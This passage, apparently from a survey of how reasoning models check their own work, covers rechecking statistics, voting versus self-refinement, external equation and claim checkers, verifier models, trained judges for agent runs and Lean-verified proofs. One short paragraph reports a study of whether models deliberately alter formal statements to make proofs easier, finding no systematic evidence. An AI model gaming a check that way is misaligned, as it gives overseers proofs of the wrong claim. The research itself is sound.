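Reasoning models already write things like "let me check that" as they work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps that four open reasoning models wrote while solving mathematics problems. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps were comments on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

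The checks can still be useful. Most steps are right, so even a perfect checker would mostly confirm them, and a few corrections can be enough to fix the final answer. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, a third of them comment on the reasoning, and half of those are rechecks. If one recheck in ten finds an error, the model corrects itself once or twice per chain.

However, the models seemed to check in the wrong places. All four commented on their own reasoning most often on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME problems in the same study. Long and colleagues then built a program that detects the start of a recheck and looks up similar past rechecks. If those rarely found anything, the program inserts a short text telling the model to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy, so many of the checks were unnecessary.

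Reasoning models sometimes recover from a mistake without openly correcting it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic mistake into a model's thinking section and let the model continue. On 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ended their thinking with a wrong result but then gave the right final answer. This silent bypass was far more common than open correction, which occurred in under 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself much more often, on 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of MATH-500 problems.

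Models rarely made these late recoveries when the mistakes were their own. Without a planted error, they reached a right final answer after wrong thinking on less than 2% of all questions. That figure is low partly because most of the thinking was right to begin with, but even when the thinking was wrong, no model corrected it in the final answer more than about 11% of the time. Phan and colleagues compared only the end of the thinking with the final answer, so their figures leave out any mistake that a model made and fixed while it was still thinking.

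Reasoning training may strengthen an ability models already have to correct errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that models without training in long reasoning also corrected planted errors within a single chain, with or without pointing them out.

There is little evidence that a review prompt adds much to these built-in checks. In Stav and colleagues' experiments, reviewing its answers gained Gemini Pro, the strongest reasoning model they tested, between 1.1 and 1.4 points on everything except satisfiability and the word games. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain these small gains, because the model had initially got two thirds of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong. Its review there corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong.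 Yang and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues also found that prompts to check for mistakes did little for the smaller reasoning models they tested.

### Reviewing or sampling again

Kamoi and colleagues criticised many studies of self-correction for not comparing it with strong alternatives, such as voting, that use a similar amount of computation. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0%. A plain vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

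The most careful comparison is *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared its accuracy with that of a vote that used the same number of tokens. None of the seven methods was reliably better than voting. Voting was more accurate in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output. Ten of those differences were statistically reliable when tested separately, but only two were after correcting for all 36 comparisons in the study.

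Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and pick the best, then compared its pick with the most common of the same eight, a method called voting. For the smallest model, voting was better by 8.0 points on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. For the largest, the advantage was only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. The gap didn't narrow in the same way for methods that rewrite answers. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting.

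The standard version of Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried.

Larger models may make better use of several candidate answers. *Learning to Refine* (2025) compares majority voting with having the model read the same candidates and write a new answer. Models with at least 14 billion parameters tended to gain more from this refinement than smaller ones.

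Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result to Mirzaei. They gave five open models, each with at least 20 billion parameters, three, six or nine attempts at each question. The attempts were either independent or built on the previous ones, with a vote at the end in both cases. Building on earlier attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, by as much as 46.7 points.

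The reason may be that the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt can stop a model before it reaches an answer. An independent attempt that is cut off contributes nothing, whereas a model that can see its unfinished work can continue it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.7% on AIME 2025 with nine independent attempts, although a single chain from the same model averaged 91.8% in Fu and colleagues' tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the advantage was at most about 4 points in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The experiment is good evidence for letting a model continue its work when tokens are limited, but much weaker evidence on whether a model can find its own mistakes.

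For small models answering questions with a single short answer, voting is the safer use of extra tokens. Nobody has run an equally careful comparison on the strongest reasoning models. The case for review is stronger when votes are hard to count. For example, a satisfiable formula can have many solutions, so several attempts may all be right without any two agreeing. Stav and colleagues also found the largest gains from review on satisfiability problems, but a short program could check every clause in those problems without error.

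## Checks from outside the model, and training models to check

Prompted reviews fail mainly because models judge their own work unreliably. More reliable verdicts could come from an outside source, such as a calculator, a second model or a proof checker, or from a model trained to judge. The resulting gain in accuracy roughly indicates how much improvement prompting alone misses.

### Testing equations as they appear

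Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, use a program that looks for finished equations in the text as the model writes. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different variables, because those usually state a condition to solve. The algebra program SymPy then calculates both sides of each remaining equation, using sample values for any variables.

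If the two sides differ, the program stops the model and deletes everything after the faulty step. It then adds a message that gives the two values and ends with "Let me redo that step." The faulty step stays in the text, and the model has to find the correction itself. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, so the program deletes only a few tokens on average. It interrupts at most three times per question.

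In the baker's chain, a check of this kind would reject 72 − 8 = 68 before the model divided 68 by 4. But it would accept 6 × 10 = 60 from a model that treats a dozen as 10, and every line of a chain that stops at takings of £48, because the equations in both cases are true.

Elimelech and colleagues gave three models 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each, with and without the checker.

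| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 2% |

The checker increased token use by 6% to 7%, far less than one extra vote would. Depending on the model, it would have rejected at least one equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers written without interruptions.

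With the checker running, 21% to 51% of those flagged wrong answers became correct. That overstates the benefit, because a model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt without help. Elimelech and colleagues compared all flagged answers with and without interruptions and found that accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher with them.

A flagged answer can still be right. The checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, but only 37.6% of the model's uninterrupted answers were wrong, so at least roughly three in ten flagged answers must have been right. Some flags were probably false alarms, since an equation can hold under a problem's assumptions but fail for an arbitrary sample value. In other cases the model probably recovered from a real error by itself.

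About 82% of Qwen3-30B's gain came from problems it solved in one to three of four other attempts. The checker therefore helped most with slips on problems the model could already solve. Part of the gain may also come from the interruption itself. The message begins with "Wait", and Yang and colleagues found that a similar phrase helped models recover without telling them what was wrong.

### Checking claims in order

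A language model can also choose what to check and leave the calculations to software. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a model breaks its solution into a list of claims. Some are about completeness, such as the claim that the solution includes every root of x² = 4. The model tests the claims in order, using mathematical software where it needs a calculation, and stops at the first failure. It then rewrites the solution from that point, for up to three rounds.

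On 170 competition problems, this method raised the average accuracy of four models from 42.2% to 63.8%. Self-Refine, which relies on prompts alone, reached 50.3% starting from the same first answers. The new method corrected 152 of 393 wrong answers and changed only 5 of 287 right answers to wrong ones. By the formula for reviews, rates like these would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below about 96%.

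The 13.5-point lead over Self-Refine is a rough measure of what prompting alone fails to correct, but it probably overstates the value of the software. Unlike Self-Refine, the method also checks one claim at a time, and it used more computation. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it averaged about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. The comparison with voting was also weak. The only voting method tested scored below the first answers, and it took three chains at a temperature of zero, which leaves little variation between them.

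Zou and colleagues prove that a solution that passes every check is correct and complete, provided that the claims cover everything the problem requires and each check is reliable. Software can make the calculations reliable, but a model still chooses the claims. If the model misreads the baker's question, it may not list a claim about subtracting the £20.

### Using another model as the checker

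A second model can judge claims that a calculator can't evaluate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine tests to find out when this helps. One model, the solver, keeps producing answers until another, the verifier, accepts one. If a is the solver's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the accuracy of accepted answers is

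precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the solver's own accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points. A verifier that accepts every answer has no gain, even if the solver is right 95% of the time and the verifier's verdicts are therefore 95% accurate.

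The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and generally largest when they checked models from a different family. (A family is a series of related models, such as Qwen3 in several sizes.) More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. When one model checked another, it accepted wrong solutions more often the more alike the two models' solutions were.

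Reasoning training strengthened this pattern, making Qwen models better at checking other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate self-check adds little because these models already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error during those first checks, it will probably miss it again in a separate one.

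Some of the advantage of unrelated models may come from differences in solver strength. A strong model that checks itself checks only a strong model's work, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker. Weaker solvers make more errors, and their errors may be easier to spot. Pairing two equally strong models may therefore not bring the same benefit. Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 and Claude often chose the same wrong option is another reason for caution.

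The task mattered as well. Verification helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with tests of factual knowledge.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

If models are poor judges of their own answers, developers could train them to judge better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on three small Qwen2.5 models. One rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems. The other rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. This second kind used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that a model couldn't get a high reward by approving everything.

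The table shows the results on six mathematics tests, followed by how accurately each version judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

| Model size | Training | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
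| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Judging | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and wrote shorter answers. This may be because a model judges an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, so training it to judge also partly trains it to solve. Alternating the two kinds of training gave scores of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% at the three model sizes, each higher than the score from training on solving alone.

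Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but less clearly for the largest. It judged 64.5% of the DeepSeek solutions correctly before training, and training to solve and training to check improved it by similar amounts, so the difference between the two kinds of training may not persist in larger models.

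The training also seems to help with errors in the middle of a chain. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the openings of 1,545 solutions to include mistakes, then asked the models to continue. Models trained to judge reached the right answer more often than untrained models, while training on solving made little difference.

Better verdicts can improve voting too, though the evidence is slight. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge also scored its sampled answers, its majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500. On AIME 2025, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, a gain of one question out of 30. Adding verdicts from the untrained model lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on one test.

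### Finding the first mistake in an agent's run

An agent's run is harder to check than a mathematics answer because it can last hundreds of steps, few of which contain an equation. Rahman and colleagues used TRAVERSE, their collection of labelled agent runs, to test whether six leading models could find the first mistake. Each model read the task and the whole run, then gave the number of the first wrong step or reported that there was none. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right step in runs that contained a mistake.

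| Judge | Software | Computer use | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

In both software and computer use, every judge found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. They did better on the biology runs, which were much shorter, but only 38 of those contained a mistake. Judges often came close. In software, GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the first mistake 48.7% of the time.

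Rahman and colleagues consider it much easier to detect that a run went wrong than to find where. The best judges' F1 scores for detection, which also penalise false alarms, were 69.9% in software and 88.2% in computer use. These scores support the claim less than they seem to, because so many runs had failed that a judge flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%.

To train a better judge, Rahman and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash explain the human labels on 1,904 software and computer-use runs. They then trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate these explanations, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward it for labelling steps correctly.

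Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from approving everything. Rahman and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout approves by the share of wrong steps that it catches. Approving every step then earns 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for finding no mistakes. On failed runs, this product made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on whether Scout judged the run as a whole correctly.

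Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose judges, including on the biology runs, a kind of task it had not seen in training. Some of this advantage may come from learning how these particular annotators decide what counts as a first mistake, whereas the other judges had only a written definition.

Scout can also choose among several finished runs of the same task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The first column gives the single-run rates, which Rahman and colleagues use as the baseline for measuring Scout's improvement.

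| Test | One run | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biological data) | 50.1% | not reported | 53.2% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large but amounts to only seven or eight of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of the tasks in one run, so Scout led the best single agent in the comparison by 1.2 points.

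These gains come from Scout's verdict on each run as a whole, so they don't show how much it helps to know where the first mistake is. Choosing among finished runs is safe for code changes in separate test environments, but it comes too late to prevent harm if every run has already emailed the baker's customers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could interrupt an agent as soon as it makes a mistake, as the equation checker does, but they did not test this.

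### A checker for every step of a proof

Formal proof is the strictest outside check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes each definition and inference in a precise language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. According to Anthropic, the agents worked largely on their own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise the theorem, thinks the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a lot about what formalisation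 can now do.

The finished proof depends on 29,511 smaller theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects an invalid proof, so the agents have to try again, but no later theorem can depend on the error. LeCun's formula therefore no longer limits the length of the proof, as long as the agents can eventually prove each part. Quanta Magazine reports an even larger effort in September, when 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Lean also checked that proof.

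Lean can reject a faulty proof, but a rejection doesn't show whether the statement is false or just needs a better proof. The Claude agents therefore reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. A second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about. These reviews were as fallible as other checks by language models, but because Lean still checked the proofs, a missed error could only waste time.

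Lean also does not keep a large project organised. In early attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me. This platform links all the statements in a single tree and records which theorems depend on which (DAPLab, 2026).

Prove2Me checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, the agents still had to rule out mistakes in how the parts fitted together, such as two theorems that each relied on the other. A full recheck recompiled the proofs, looked for circular dependencies and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

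The guarantee also depends on the checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since patched, that let a false proof pass. Running a second, independent checker reduces this risk. Anthropic used two external checkers on its proof.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If an agent translates "How much did the baker make?" into a statement about takings, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is £48, because the misreading is in the statement and every step of the proof is valid.

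When a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof, the statement often doesn't match the problem. In *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) tested the automatic prover Aristotle on 823 problems from an analysis textbook. Lean accepted its proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the problem.

Feedback from the checker does little to correct this. *Counterexample-Carrying FormalRx* reports that when three models revised their work using Lean's messages, the share that Lean accepted rose by 23–61%. But in the strictest test of one model, only 13 of 204 outputs both passed Lean and had the right meaning. The messages helped the models write valid Lean, which is a different skill from interpreting the problem correctly.

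A model could also deliberately change the statement to make it easier to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems and found no evidence that the models did so systematically when they wrote the statement and proof together. Mistranslation therefore seems a more likely cause of most wrong statements, at least on problems like these.

For a long proof, people mainly need to check the final statement and the definitions it uses. If an intermediate theorem differs slightly from what its name suggests, the final theorem is still true as long as Lean accepts the whole proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was an easy case, because its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A person wrote the statement in one line, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

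The Poincaré conjecture, which characterises the three-dimensional sphere, requires more advanced concepts to state. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture (2026)* describes a proof of about 2.8 million lines that AI agents wrote under the direction of three engineers. Lean could check the proof, but people still had to read the statements. Mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the most important intermediate statements, and a program compared the result with target statements that used only Mathlib's definitions.
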